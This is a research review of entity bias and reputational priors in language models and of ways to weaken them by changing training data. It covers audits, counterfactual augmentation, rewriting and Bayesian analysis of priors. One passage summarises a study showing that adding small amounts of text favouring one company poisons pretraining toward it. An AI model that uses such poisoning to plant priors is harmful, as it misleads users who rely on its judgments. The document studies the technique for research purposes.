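# Changing training data to reduce stereotypes and reputation effects in language models

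## What stereotype and reputational priors are, and the proposal to reduce them through data

Large language models learn from large collections of text to continue a passage or answer a question. Organisations increasingly use them to judge documents as well as write them, for instance to grade a company's financial risk or assess the credibility of a government's promises. These judgements can depend on the name in a document as well as on what the document reports. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) set out to measure this effect in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*.

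One of their test sentences describes a country that published an ambitious plan and then could not back up its funding claims when partners asked for proof. The model must label the country's conduct "credible" or "not credible", and the correct label is "not credible" whether the sentence names Sweden or Algeria. If a model leans further towards "credible" for Sweden, only the name can explain the difference. Across sixteen models, the name shifted the labels, generally in favour of Western and wealthier countries.

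An entity is a particular named thing, such as Sweden, Algeria, or a specific person, company, university or newspaper. A prior is a model's expectation about an entity or a group of people before it processes the evidence it is given. A stereotype is a prior that generalises about the traits or behaviour of a social group, such as the belief that women make poor engineers. A reputational prior is about how good, trustworthy or risky one named entity is. Entity bias is the measurable change in a model's judgement that results from these priors when only the name is swapped in a text that already determines the answer. Elbouanani and colleagues also call it "prior-driven hallucination", because the model relies on learned associations instead of the information in the text.

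Entity bias can have causes other than a good or bad reputation. For example, *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which GPT-3.5 was given a sentence saying that Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99, and had to decide whether the sentence made him a founder or a visitor. It answered "founder", which is true of Gates but is not his role in the sentence.

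Newer models handle plain facts of this sort better. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three current commercial models short texts about ordinary people who shared names with 995 public figures. When the text contradicted what the model had learned about the public figure's occupation, age or country, none of the three ever answered with the learned fact. When the text omitted these details, one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave the public figure's occupation 17 percentage points more often than when the person in the text had an invented name.

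Reputation seems harder to keep out. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, acting as shopping, hotel and literature search agents. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the same product 27 percentage points more often under the name of a shop it tended to favour than under the name of one it tended to avoid. Across the twelve models, when an agent chose exactly one of two items, and the one from a preferred website met one fewer requirement than the one from an avoided website, the agent chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time.

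### Why a model learns attitudes together with facts

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text one word (more exactly, one word fragment) at a time. For a text made up of the words w₁, w₂, … w_T, training adjusts the model so as to lower the sum

−Σ log P(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}).

Here P is the probability the model assigned to the actual next word. The sum falls whenever P rises, and it has no term for whether the word is used to report something or to judge it.

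A descriptive statement is a claim about what is or was the case, which a reader can check, such as "the company TEPCO ran the Fukushima nuclear plant." A normative statement is a judgment about what is good or bad or what ought to be done, such as "nobody should trust TEPCO again." If writers often put the company's name near words of blame, a model will predict their text better by learning to expect those words, just as it will by learning where the plant is.

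The timing of stereotype learning fits this account. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 versions of models saved during training. In a one-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2, the preference for stereotyped wording rose most steeply within roughly the first 7% of pretraining, alongside general language ability, and then stayed roughly level. The researchers conjecture that stereotypes are simply frequent word pairings, which a model learns through the same signal as the rest of the language. They found that models preferred a stereotyped sentence more strongly when its key words appeared together more often in the training text. This is a correlation, though it holds across two families of models and most types of bias.

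*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for a named government, China's. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese text, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the Chinese state, other state-controlled news matched to it by topic and date, or a random sample of Chinese web text. All three made the model's answers more favourable to China's government, and the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original in almost 80% of comparisons. The two kinds of news covered similar events, so much of the difference between their effects probably comes from how the scripted articles described those events.

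Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual steps, in which the model trains first on curated pairs of requests and responses and then on people's preferences between alternative answers. In practice, the preferences often come from other models instead.

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, tracked brand preferences through both steps in three families of open models. One pretrained model, given the opening "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. Given "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10. So pretraining had already associated Chrome with being well known and Firefox with being recommended. Training on example responses mostly left the recommended brand unchanged.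 Preference training then shifted the models' choices by 11 to 24 percentage points, away from the market leader and towards the brand that current models tend to recommend.

Parikh found only three relevant requests, among 260,000 pairs of answers in one preference dataset, where the preferred answer named the brand in question. A developer who searched that data for brand names would have found almost nothing to correct. Parikh suspects that the tendency to favor the brand comes from the models that judged the answers, but has only partial evidence for this.

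### The proposal

Elbouanani and colleagues end their paper by recommending changes to how training datasets are designed and curated, including explicit efforts to "disentangle descriptive information from reputational and normative stereotypes". For the unverified funding claims, this would mean that a model still learns about Algeria's economy, its government and the agreements it has kept or broken, without also learning to treat an Algerian promise as less credible than a Swedish one.

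Their study audited existing models and did not train any, so it did not test the proposal it concludes with. The paper also doesn't explain how a developer would do the disentangling, or at which stage of training.

The evidence that the bias comes from training data is indirect. Models from developers in the United States, China, Canada and France showed similar patterns, as did models that had not yet gone through post-training. Training text common to all of them is a natural explanation. Elbouanani and colleagues say only that exposure to training data contributes to the bias, and they do not trace it to a particular stage. They found that instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced the bias overall without changing its direction. They add that post-training may introduce its own biases through annotators' views and the guidelines companies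 write for them, and Parikh's results on brands are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

Yahia and colleagues make a similar recommendation for stereotypes, arguing that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their results also suggest that an ordinary change of sources won't be enough, since models trained on 25 different mixtures of text had broadly similar bias profiles.

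### Five ways to change the data

A data intervention is a deliberate change to the text that a model learns from. Developers already make such changes for other reasons, sometimes with side effects. Frauen and colleagues note that filters for toxic language can remove a disproportionate share of text in dialect, and that deleting duplicates changes how often a fact appears. They write the effect of making choice a instead of choice a′ as the expected value of Y(a) − Y(a′), where Y is some outcome. In this proposal, a would be the altered corpus, a′ the original corpus, and Y the strength of the prior in the resulting model.

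Five kinds of intervention target a prior. Filtering removes passages, documents or whole sources from the training data. Swapping replaces one group or name with another, usually through counterfactual data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing sentences. For example, if the data contains "the engineer checked his drawings", this method adds "the engineer checked her drawings". Rewriting removes the evaluation from a passage but keeps its facts. Labelling, a related method, keeps the wording and attaches a note, for instance on whose opinion the passage expresses. Adding puts new text about an entity into the corpus or makes existing text more frequent. Fine-tuning trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, without changing the original corpus.

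At least two of these can move a reputational prior. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding small amounts of text favouring one of two rival companies shifted small models towards that company, although later instruction tuning removed much of the effect, especially in the larger of these models. The study tested an attack, so it is evidence that added text can create a prior, which is easier than removing one. Song and colleagues weakened an existing prior. Three models chose Amazon over other shops in 54% to 63% of cases where the products were equally good, and further training on balanced examples brought the figure close to 50%.

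The alternatives to changing the training text act on the prompt, the output or the model's internals. The simplest is to hide the name. In Wang and Song's experiments, replacing the name with a placeholder completely removed the celebrity effect, and so did adding one sentence stating that the person only shared a name with somebody famous. Both made gender labelling somewhat worse.

Hiding a name also removes any legitimate information it carries. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, masked company names for a model that judges whether an advertisement suits a search. This made little difference to general searches, but the model did worse when the user was looking for a particular company. Instructions can also fall short. When Song and colleagues told agents that a shop's web address had no relation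 to the product's price, their preference between shops barely changed. Telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preference, but this replaces one prior with another and requires knowing beforehand which shop the model disfavours.

Developers can also correct a model's outputs, for example by re-ranking a list of recommendations, or edit its internal representations by finding the direction that encodes gender and subtracting it. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, say such edits need little compute but are shallow, and cite work that recovered traces of the bias afterwards. They consider changes made before training more stable, but testing each one means training a model from scratch. This takes more than 500 GPU hours even for BERT, a small model by today's standards, which helps explain why researchers have mostly worked on finished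 models. Retraining is hard to justify when users can hide the name without losing anything. The argument for changing the data is strongest when the name has to stay visible or when users will not know they need a safeguard.

### Why findings about groups may not carry over to named entities

Most experiments with data interventions concern social groups, especially women and men. Models learn about named entities in the same way, so changes in the training text should matter there too. The same methods are much less certain to work, mainly because many facts about an entity are true only of that entity.

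Swapping a woman for a man in a sentence about repairing an engine leaves it just as plausible, but swapping Sweden and Algeria throughout an encyclopedia produces many false statements about capitals, languages and wars. Elbouanani and colleagues avoided this problem in their audit by writing test sentences without details specific to one entity, but ordinary training text is full of such details. Deletion has a related problem because it removes facts about the entities. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed every sentence mentioning certain entities from a body of Persian web text specifically to prevent a model from learning facts about them from that text.

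It is also less clear what success would look like. Common tests of stereotyping treat a model as neutral when it prefers the stereotyped sentence half the time. No such midpoint exists for companies or governments, because some have worse records than others. TEPCO and Venezuela's state oil company PDVSA scored low in the audit, and Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that widely reported controversies may explain both scores. They accept that their scores may partly reflect "world-knowledge-like priors". A model trained only on sober descriptions of the Fukushima disaster might still associate TEPCO with trouble. The name should make no difference when a text settles the answer, but in other cases somebody has to decide which expectations are fair.

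How often a group or name appears in the training data also matters. In the small corpus that Trhlik and colleagues used, terms for men made up 2.07% of the text and terms for women 1.03%, but terms relating to Black people made up only 0.035%. Most individual companies and politicians will be rarer still, which leaves fewer sentences to alter. Frequency may also affect what a model learns. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, Chan, Huang and Elazar (2026) trained small models on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The models relied for a phase of training on how often the names appeared, and with too few relevant examples they never learned to answer correctly.

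Results do not transfer reliably from one social group to another. Trhlik and colleagues applied the same edit to the internal representations of several models, aiming one version at gender and another at race. The gender version lowered overall bias, but the race version did not and also made the models less accurate.

Some cases fall in between, because the name of a country often stands for its people. For example, Yahia and colleagues use a test sentence about Italy being full of lazy people. Replacing "Italy" with "Sweden" in that sentence edits a stereotype, but the same replacement in a sentence about the Renaissance puts an error into the training data.

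## Deciding which associations are facts and which are stereotypes

A simple way for a developer to separate facts from reputation is to ask what a reader could check. The table applies this test to five sentences about Norvane, an invented chemical company.

| Kind of sentence | Example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable event | In 2021 a court fined Norvane €2 million for releasing solvent into a river. | The court's judgment |
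| Statistic about a class | Chemical companies pay more pollution fines per plant than food companies. | The fines across both industries, which leave Norvane's own conduct open |
| Attributed opinion | The campaign group Clear Rivers calls Norvane "a serial polluter". | Whether the group said it |
| Unattributed evaluation | Norvane is a disreputable company. | Nothing, until somebody defines "disreputable" |
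| Sweeping generalisation | Norvane never tells inspectors the truth. | Whether Norvane has ever filed an honest report |

The statements that a company was fined and that campaigners called it "a serial polluter" are both descriptive, and a developer can keep them as long as the remark is attributed to the campaigners. Without that attribution, "a serial polluter" becomes an evaluation. Sweeping generalisations about a company also look descriptive, but a single counterexample refutes them. Many stereotypes about social groups have the same form.

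Statistics about a class of firms are harder to sort into facts and stereotypes, because they can be true and still reveal nothing about a particular firm. In the audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, where 0 is the average company, financial firms scored +0.10 when models rated product quality and −0.14 when models looked for regulatory violations. Agricultural firms showed the reverse pattern. Regulators may well fine banks more often than farms, in which case the association is accurate. It was still irrelevant in the audit, because each sentence already made clear whether the firm had broken a rule.

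*Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) builds a test on this difference. Its factual questions come from 19 US statistics, and its fairness questions describe everyday situations that can prompt known errors of judgment, such as favouring one's own group. A model that promotes diversity regardless of the statistics scores lower on the factual questions.

Real sentences often mix these kinds. "A court finally caught up with the notorious polluter Norvane and fined it €2 million" describes one event, the fine, and adds two judgments, "finally caught up with" and "notorious". The single word "dumped" both describes a release and implies that somebody is to blame for it. A developer who keeps or deletes whole sentences will therefore retain judgments or lose facts, which is the main reason to rewrite text instead.

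### When every sentence is true

Suppose inspectors visited Norvane and its rival, Castor, 40 times each in ten years and found two equally serious violations at each. One of Norvane's happened near a capital city, so newspapers published 300 articles about Norvane's violations and five about Castor's. Nobody wrote about the 76 clean inspections.

Each of those articles may contain only checkable events, so a developer who follows the table will keep them all. A model trained on them will probably still associate Norvane with violations much more strongly than it does Castor, because it learns from how often words appear together. The selection of sentences has created a reputation that the firms' records do not support.

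To find this fault, the developer needs to compare the coverage with an outside record, here the inspectors' files, because it doesn't show in any single sentence. The right correction is also debatable. Giving every violation equal space works for these two firms, but if one spill had poisoned a town's water, most people would expect the training data to include more about it.

### When a prior may change the verdict

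Some probability helps to separate mistakes from defensible uses of a prior. Suppose a model has to judge from a document whether a firm broke a rule. Bayes' rule gives the odds after reading:

odds of a violation after reading = prior odds × P(document | violation) / P(document | no violation).

Suppose the prior odds of guilt are 4:1 for Norvane (80%) and 1:4 for Castor (20%). If the document is 100 times more likely to exist when the firm is innocent, the odds fall to 4:100 for Norvane (about 3.8%) and 1:400 for Castor (about 0.25%). A model that finds Norvane guilty and Castor innocent on this evidence has made an error, even if both priors were accurate.

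If the document favours innocence by only 2:1, the odds of guilt fall to 2:1 (67%) for Norvane and 1:8 (11%) for Castor. A model that convicts whenever guilt is more likely than not will then convict Norvane and acquit Castor. The different verdicts now follow from the priors, without any mistake in reasoning. With these priors, evidence that favours innocence by more than 4:1 should clear both firms.

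An agency's decision to investigate also depends on its threshold. If it opens an inquiry whenever the chance of a violation exceeds 2%, it would investigate only Norvane, even after reading the stronger document.

By this reasoning, a changed label in Elbouanani and colleagues' audit is an error. But their score uses the model's probabilities to compare each entity with the average entity, so it would also reflect the gap between 3.8% and 0.25%, which a perfect reasoner with these priors would produce too. The score alone therefore cannot distinguish a faulty judgment from an ordinary prior.

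When the evidence is weak, it matters whether the prior is accurate. The prior about Norvane is inaccurate if it comes from the 300 articles, because the two firms have the same record. If Norvane had broken the rules far more often, the prior would be accurate, and whether to count it against the firm would be a normative question. A bank setting an interest rate will normally want to use a borrower's history, while a court trying a new charge may have good reasons to disregard the defendant's.

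Current models do not follow this arithmetic closely. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, asked four models to choose which of two simulated patients should have priority. Each patient was described by a list of numbers, some of which always predicted how ill the patient was. Others differed between two hidden groups, and the researchers controlled how strongly these predicted illness. They gave eighty example patients with risk scores to the models and to a Bayesian regression that served as the standard. They then replaced one patient's group-linked numbers with the values that patient would have had in the other group, and measured how far the choice shifted.

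When the group-linked numbers predicted nothing, the regression's choices did not shift on average, but the models' choices shifted by 21 to 29 percentage points. As the researchers made the numbers more predictive, the regression's shift rose to 23 points, while the models' shifts barely changed. For each point the regression's shift rose, the shifts of three of the models rose by an average of 0.05 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash shifted by 24 points when the correct shift was 0 and by 21 when it was 23. An audit that recorded only the size of the shift would miss that the first result is almost entirely error and the second is close to correct.

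The format of the information also mattered. Qwen3.7-max shifted by 27 points when the categories read "level 1" to "level 4", and by 10 when the same categories had arbitrary two-letter codes. The study tested fields in a prompt, so it doesn't directly measure how models weigh a company's reputation. But it suggests that correcting a prior in the training data won't be enough to make a model give it the right weight.

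### Describing a difference and acting on it

Some differences between groups are facts that a model should recognise. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, call the ability to recognise such differences difference awareness and measure it with eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. Four are descriptive, with factual questions such as which of two religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum because of persecution in a particular country. The other four are normative, with questions such as which of two assumptions about a person would be more harmful, or who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

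In each benchmark, half of the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike. The difference-awareness score is the share of correct answers to the questions that call for a distinction, and random guessing would score one third. Most earlier fairness tests cannot detect when a model fails to make such distinctions. The researchers reviewed 37 of these tests and found that 32 rewarded models for treating groups identically.

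Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, both released in 2024, scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. Prompts telling models to avoid bias nearly always reduced difference awareness. After such a prompt, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation could answer that neither sex was. Changes to training data could do similar damage, so testing difference awareness is also a useful way to check for side effects.

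Wang and colleagues chose not to build benchmarks on prompts such as "The woman worked as", because it is unclear whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it should be. Many questions about companies have the same ambiguity. Parikh avoided it by using separate prompts to ask which web browser is well known and which one to recommend.

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) uses 697 scenarios, each describing two candidates with identical qualifications, one with a historically privileged identity and one with a marginalised identity. For each scenario, one prompt asks the model who is likely to succeed and another asks who should. The score is the share of "should" answers that treat the candidates equally minus the share of "likely" answers that do. A model scores close to 1 if it predicts discrimination but treats the candidates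 equally when asked who should succeed.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.52. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, mainly because it almost never predicted that the candidates would fare differently. In 255 scenarios, the "should" prompt also included an instruction to pick one candidate. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose to +0.02. The Claude results are encouraging for the proposal to disentangle facts from norms, since these models often described a disparity without acting on it. The study does not identify what part of their training produced this. The score also doesn't measure whether predictions are correct, so a model could score well with inaccurate predictions.

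The scores depend heavily on wording. In a simplified version of the prompts, removing one cue word such as "should" or "likely" changed a model's average score by as much as 0.46. When forced to choose between identical candidates, all six models favoured whoever came first in the prompt. Naming the candidates made equal treatment about 6 percentage points less common.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, offer another explanation for the low scores on difference awareness. They argue that models often know about the relevant differences but fall back on the easier rule of treating everybody the same. Their prompting method makes the model decide whether group membership matters before it answers the question. They compared it with four other prompting methods on the four normative benchmarks from Wang and colleagues, and it gave the best difference-awareness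 score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

Some of that gain came from the opposite shortcut, assuming that group membership matters. On questions about affirmative action, GPT-5.6 Luna decided that it mattered 97% of the time, although it mattered in only half of them. The model's difference awareness rose from 77% to 90%, but its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. When the researchers told the model whether group membership mattered, accuracy reached 86%.

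On these questions, the model was much better at applying a distinction it was given than at drawing one itself. This gives some support to marking the distinction in advance, though the researchers marked it in a prompt, not in training data. The approach also didn't work on two of the four benchmarks, where the models did about as well with deliberately wrong first decisions as with correct ones.

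### Why labels for facts and labels for judgments differ

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found a problem with training a model on facts alone and letting it infer the judgments. They invented four rules, covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments on a forum. According to the University of Toronto, where several of the researchers work, being large, badly groomed or aggressive counted against a dog.

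For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments. Twenty people looked at each item and recorded whether it had the prohibited features, without seeing the rule. Another twenty saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it. The first group reported prohibited features more often than the second reported violations, even though an item breaks the rule exactly when it has one of the features. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Telling the first group what the assessment was for did not remove it.

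The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels. Those trained on the factual labels found more violations than people who had judged directly whether the rule was broken. This reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistaken judgment could harm somebody.

These were small classifiers, and many of the "facts" were matters of degree, such as whether a dog is large. Still, the result suggests that developers can't count on a purely factual corpus to produce fair judgments. A model that learned only the facts about Norvane might judge the company more harshly than people who knew the same facts. The finding also matters for sorting the training text, because annotators asked whether a phrase is evaluative may flag more text than annotators asked whether to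 remove it. A developer should therefore ask about the action it plans to take.

### Resnik's argument that models cannot draw the line

In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2025) argues that models trained only on patterns of words have no basis for separating acceptable associations from harmful ones. Resnik compares three statements about nurses. The first, that a nurse is a healthcare worker, is true by definition. The second, that a nurse is likely to wear blue at work, happens to be true and is harmless to use. The third, that a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, may also be true, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit.

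All three statements match patterns in human text, and the pretraining objective does not distinguish between them. Resnik doubts that later training on human preferences can fix this, because that training has to keep the model close to its pretrained version to preserve its abilities, and because it replaces the biases of many writers with those of far fewer raters.

Resnik also gives a formal definition of bias:

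B = 1 / D(P(o | a) ‖ P(o)).

Here P(o | a) is the distribution of a system's outputs given an input a, P(o) is the distribution when it ignores the input, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. A system that never responds to evidence has D = 0 and infinite bias, and so does a perfect reasoner whose input contains no evidence. Resnik accepts that bias in this sense can be harmless.

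For harmful bias, Resnik compares the system's outputs with those it would give if its input contained no information it ought not to use. When that information is a company's name, the comparison comes close to measuring entity bias. The published formula again takes the inverse of the divergence between the outputs, which would give the highest bias score to a system that ignored the forbidden information completely. Resnik seems to intend the divergence itself.

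Resnik's argument does not rule out separating facts from stereotypes in the data before training. Resnik assumes that the training text is a huge and mostly unsystematic sample, "as opposed to selected materials that may give rise to less bias", and acknowledges that the conclusion could change if this assumption does. Resnik also acknowledges offering no proof that pretrained models fail to encode the distinction. If people sort the text before training, the model doesn't have to learn the distinction on its own.

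Resnik's reasoning suggests that sorting might achieve less than a developer hopes, because models also learn indirect associations. *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae rarely appear together, but both appear near the word "outnumbered", so a model can connect them. Likewise, a developer could delete every sentence that calls Norvane untrustworthy, and a model could still connect the name with the word because both often occur near "fined" and "spill".

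The link between nurses and women is also difficult because much of it comes from true, unobjectionable sentences about particular nurses, and a scheme that sorts sentences by kind would keep them all. To weaken the link, a developer has to change how often such sentences occur, which makes the corpus less representative of actual nurses. For Norvane, a similar change would make the corpus more accurate by bringing the coverage closer to the inspectors' record.

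The Claude models' ability to separate "likely" from "should" is not enough to refute Resnik, who anticipates this kind of evidence. He cites research in which models described African Americans in positive terms but still showed prejudice against speakers of their dialect. To answer him convincingly, researchers would have to train models on sorted text and test them indirectly, without mentioning the group or reputation at issue.

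### Who should draw the line

Researchers disagree about who should make these decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues expect judgments to vary between cultures and over time, and want public oversight of such systems to consider whether the right groups take part. They also want developers to publish the questions they ask annotators. Resnik objects to small groups of technologists setting standards for everyone, and asks developers to state their moral reasoning openly and work with other disciplines. As an example of how standards change, Resnik notes that people in the 1930s looked down on wearing glasses, a prejudice few would think to test for now.

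Wang and colleagues leave more of the choice to users, who can select the benchmarks that match their purpose and values. Bhargava and colleagues aim for equal treatment of equally qualified candidates, but acknowledge that supporters of affirmative action may think it right to favour the disadvantaged candidate.

People and organizations named in training data have an interest in how they are described. Norvane's lawyers might call reports of an old fine a reputation effect, while campaigners might defend "serial polluter" as a fair summary of the facts. An official record can settle some of these disputes, but records have faults too. Balagopalan and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a system for predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes. It was trained on rearrest data, which depend on police decisions as well as on crime.

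A pretraining corpus also affects every later use of a model, so a developer who removes an accurate prior from it makes the same choice for banks, journalists and courts, which may have good reasons to want different things. This is a reason to use the corpus to correct priors that conflict with the record, and to leave decisions about accurate priors to the people who adapt the model for a particular task. But this approach relies on models to use or ignore a prior when told to, which Song and colleagues' shopping agents largely failed to do.

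## Measuring the prior before changing the data

A developer who wants to weaken a prior must first measure it in the existing model to have a baseline for the retrained one. Elbouanani and colleagues conducted the largest audit so far of priors about named entities. Its score is easy to misread without working through the calculation.

### How the entity-swap audit works

The audit starts from templates, which are sentences with a placeholder X where the name will go. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 templates for each of twelve tasks. For each template, it received a target label and a few keywords, with instructions to imply the label without stating it and to leave out real places and events. Every label in a task has the same number of templates.

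A model then reads each template with each entity's name filled in and chooses a label. The researchers record the probability of every possible label, not just the model's choice, and combine these probabilities into an expected score:

s(e, t) = Σ w(l) × P(l | t, e).

Here e is the entity, t is the template, and w(l) is the weight of label l. Labels more favorable to the entity always have higher weights. "Credible" has weight 2 and "not credible" has weight 1, and the weights for regulatory violations run from 6 for no violation to 1 for fraud.

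Some templates describe good conduct and others bad, so raw scores differ between templates whatever the name. To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average score of all entities on that template, μ(t), and divide by the standard deviation, σ(t):

δ(e, t) = (s(e, t) − μ(t)) / σ(t).

They average δ over all the templates in a task, and then over the four tasks for that kind of entity.

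For example, the correct label for the template about funding claims that collapsed is "not credible". Scoring "credible" as 1 and "not credible" as 0, instead of 2 and 1, makes the raw score equal to the probability of "credible" and leaves the normalised scores unchanged. If that probability is 0.8 for country A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.245. A's normalised score is then (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.245, or about +1.22, B's is 0 and C's is about −1.22.

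A normalised score of zero means average for this set of countries, not neutral or correct. The correct raw score here is 0 for all three, so the model judges C most accurately, although C has the lowest normalised score. The model is undecided about B in a case that the text settles, yet B's normalised score makes it look unbiased. Adding ten countries with raw scores of 0.95 would raise the mean to about 0.85 and push A's normalised score below zero, without any change in the model.

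Normalising discards the size of the gaps as well. Raw scores of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02 also become +1.22, 0 and −1.22, though the model would now label all three countries correctly. If a data intervention shrank every gap to a tenth of its size, the normalised scores would stay the same, and the developer might conclude that it had failed. After averaging, the score mostly reflects how consistently a model ranks an entity above or below the others. A before-and-after comparison should therefore use the raw probabilities, or normalise both models' scores with the original model's mean and standard deviation.

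### What the audit found

The audit covered 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies. Sixteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, labelled the sentences in English, Russian and Chinese, with four versions of the prompt. This produced about 1.9 billion data points. The models had 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the newest dated from April 2025.

With so much data, almost any difference is statistically significant. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore averaged the results for each entity before testing them, and reported Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two means by a standard deviation. They treat values below 0.2 as negligible and values of 0.8 or more as large.

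| Comparison | Mean scores | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Centre and left-wing politicians / right-wing and far-right politicians | +0.040 / −0.052 | 0.96 |
| Female / male politicians | +0.075 / −0.019 | 0.99 |
| Western industrialised countries / Global South | +0.277 / −0.053 | 1.94 |
| Western companies / Global South companies | +0.045 / −0.023 | 0.60 |
| Larger / smaller models (size of bias, ignoring direction) | 0.105 / 0.076 | 0.29 |
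| Instruction-tuned / base models (size of bias, ignoring direction) | 0.346 / 0.432 | 0.09 |

Countries showed the widest gaps, from +0.62 for Sweden to −1.26 for North Korea. Among politicians, Jacinda Ardern scored highest at +0.55 and Donald Trump lowest at −0.87. Because most of the other politicians scored close to zero, a gap of only 0.09 between left and right can have a d of almost 1. That value shows that the two groups differ reliably, but it is weak evidence of how often a name changes a label.

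Averages over several tasks can hide opposite biases. Israel averaged +0.149 on three tasks and −0.427 on breaches of international law. The United States, China, Russia and Britain also scored poorly on that task. Models rated African companies lower on product quality but were less likely to identify regulatory violations in their conduct. A developer who corrected the reputation of African companies as a single quantity could improve one of these judgments and worsen the other.

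The results for lesser-known politicians may have little to do with reputation. The two politicians whom the models treated most alike were Rafael Palacios and Rafael Aguilar, and most of the other closest pairs also had the same or similar first names. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that models rely on the name when they have little information about the person. Rewriting articles about Palacios would probably have little effect on this, because the expectation comes from other people called Rafael.

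The paper's findings about kinds of models are weaker than its abstract suggests. Larger models were somewhat more biased, but the effect was small, and the reduction from instruction tuning was negligible on the researchers' own scale. The paper reports the same two means, 0.346 and 0.432, for instruction tuning and for a different comparison (how much scores vary between languages), where d is 0.43, so one of the two results is probably a reporting error. Language mattered more than the kind of model. The average size of the bias was 0.203 in English and less than 0.09 in Russian and Chinese, though its direction was mostly the same.

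To check the artificial sentences against real text, the researchers took news sentences, tweets, financial reports and fact-checked statements and replaced the names in them with placeholders. They then compared each entity's score on this text with its score on the artificial sentences for the same task. For Llama-3-70B in English, the correlations ranged from 0.88 to 0.95. Most correlations for the other models were also high, but the lowest was 0.57. GPT-5.1 had rewritten some of the real sentences to remove clues such as gender or place, so the comparison was with edited real text. The correlations show that entities rank in a similar order on both kinds of text, but not that the order is unfair.

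### Do the sentences settle the answer?

The audit counts any effect of the name as bias because the sentence is supposed to determine the label. Some of the published examples determine it less clearly than others. In one, a company has delays and irregularities that worry the people affected, and the model must rate its financial risk as none, low, moderate or high. A careful analyst might choose "moderate" for a state-backed utility and "high" for a start-up. In another, a country broke several conventions by restricting minorities' part in government, and the model must choose between "ordinary breach" and "serious violation". The name could reasonably affect that choice too.

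The models' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, also varied widely between tasks. It was 0.87 for credibility, which has two labels, and 0.38 for regulatory violations, which has six. Six labels are harder to tell apart than two, so the low score doesn't prove that the sentences are ambiguous. However, Elbouanani and colleagues describe checking the sentences' length, complexity and translation, but not whether human readers would choose the intended labels.

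They partly answer the objection. If names supplied useful background knowledge, one might expect better accuracy for some entities, but no entity's F1 score was more than 0.01 above average. Entities with strong scores in either direction tended to do worse, and North Korea's F1 score on credibility was 0.16 below average. However, the intended labels are designed not to depend on the name, so even sensible use of background knowledge would count as an error.

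A developer could resolve much of this with little effort by asking several people to label the templates with the X still in place and keeping only the templates on which they agree. Counting changed labels separately from changed probabilities would also help, because when the evidence is strong, only the labels have to match, as in the Norvane example.

### Universities, brands and news sources

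Three other audits from 2026 measure reputational priors. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) asked four small or older models to score applicants from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios, such as hiring a scientist or approving a business loan. The applicants had different names and universities but otherwise identical credentials. Applicants from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) scored 0.297 points higher than those from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador (95% confidence interval 0.175 to 0.422). The largest gap between English, Latin American and Arabic names was 0.094, and its confidence interval included zero.

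Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that later training has eliminated measurable discrimination by name but not by institution. The claim about names is too strong, because they used only one name for each origin and their interval includes gaps of up to 0.2. Still, an audit limited to personal names would have missed the larger effect of institution.

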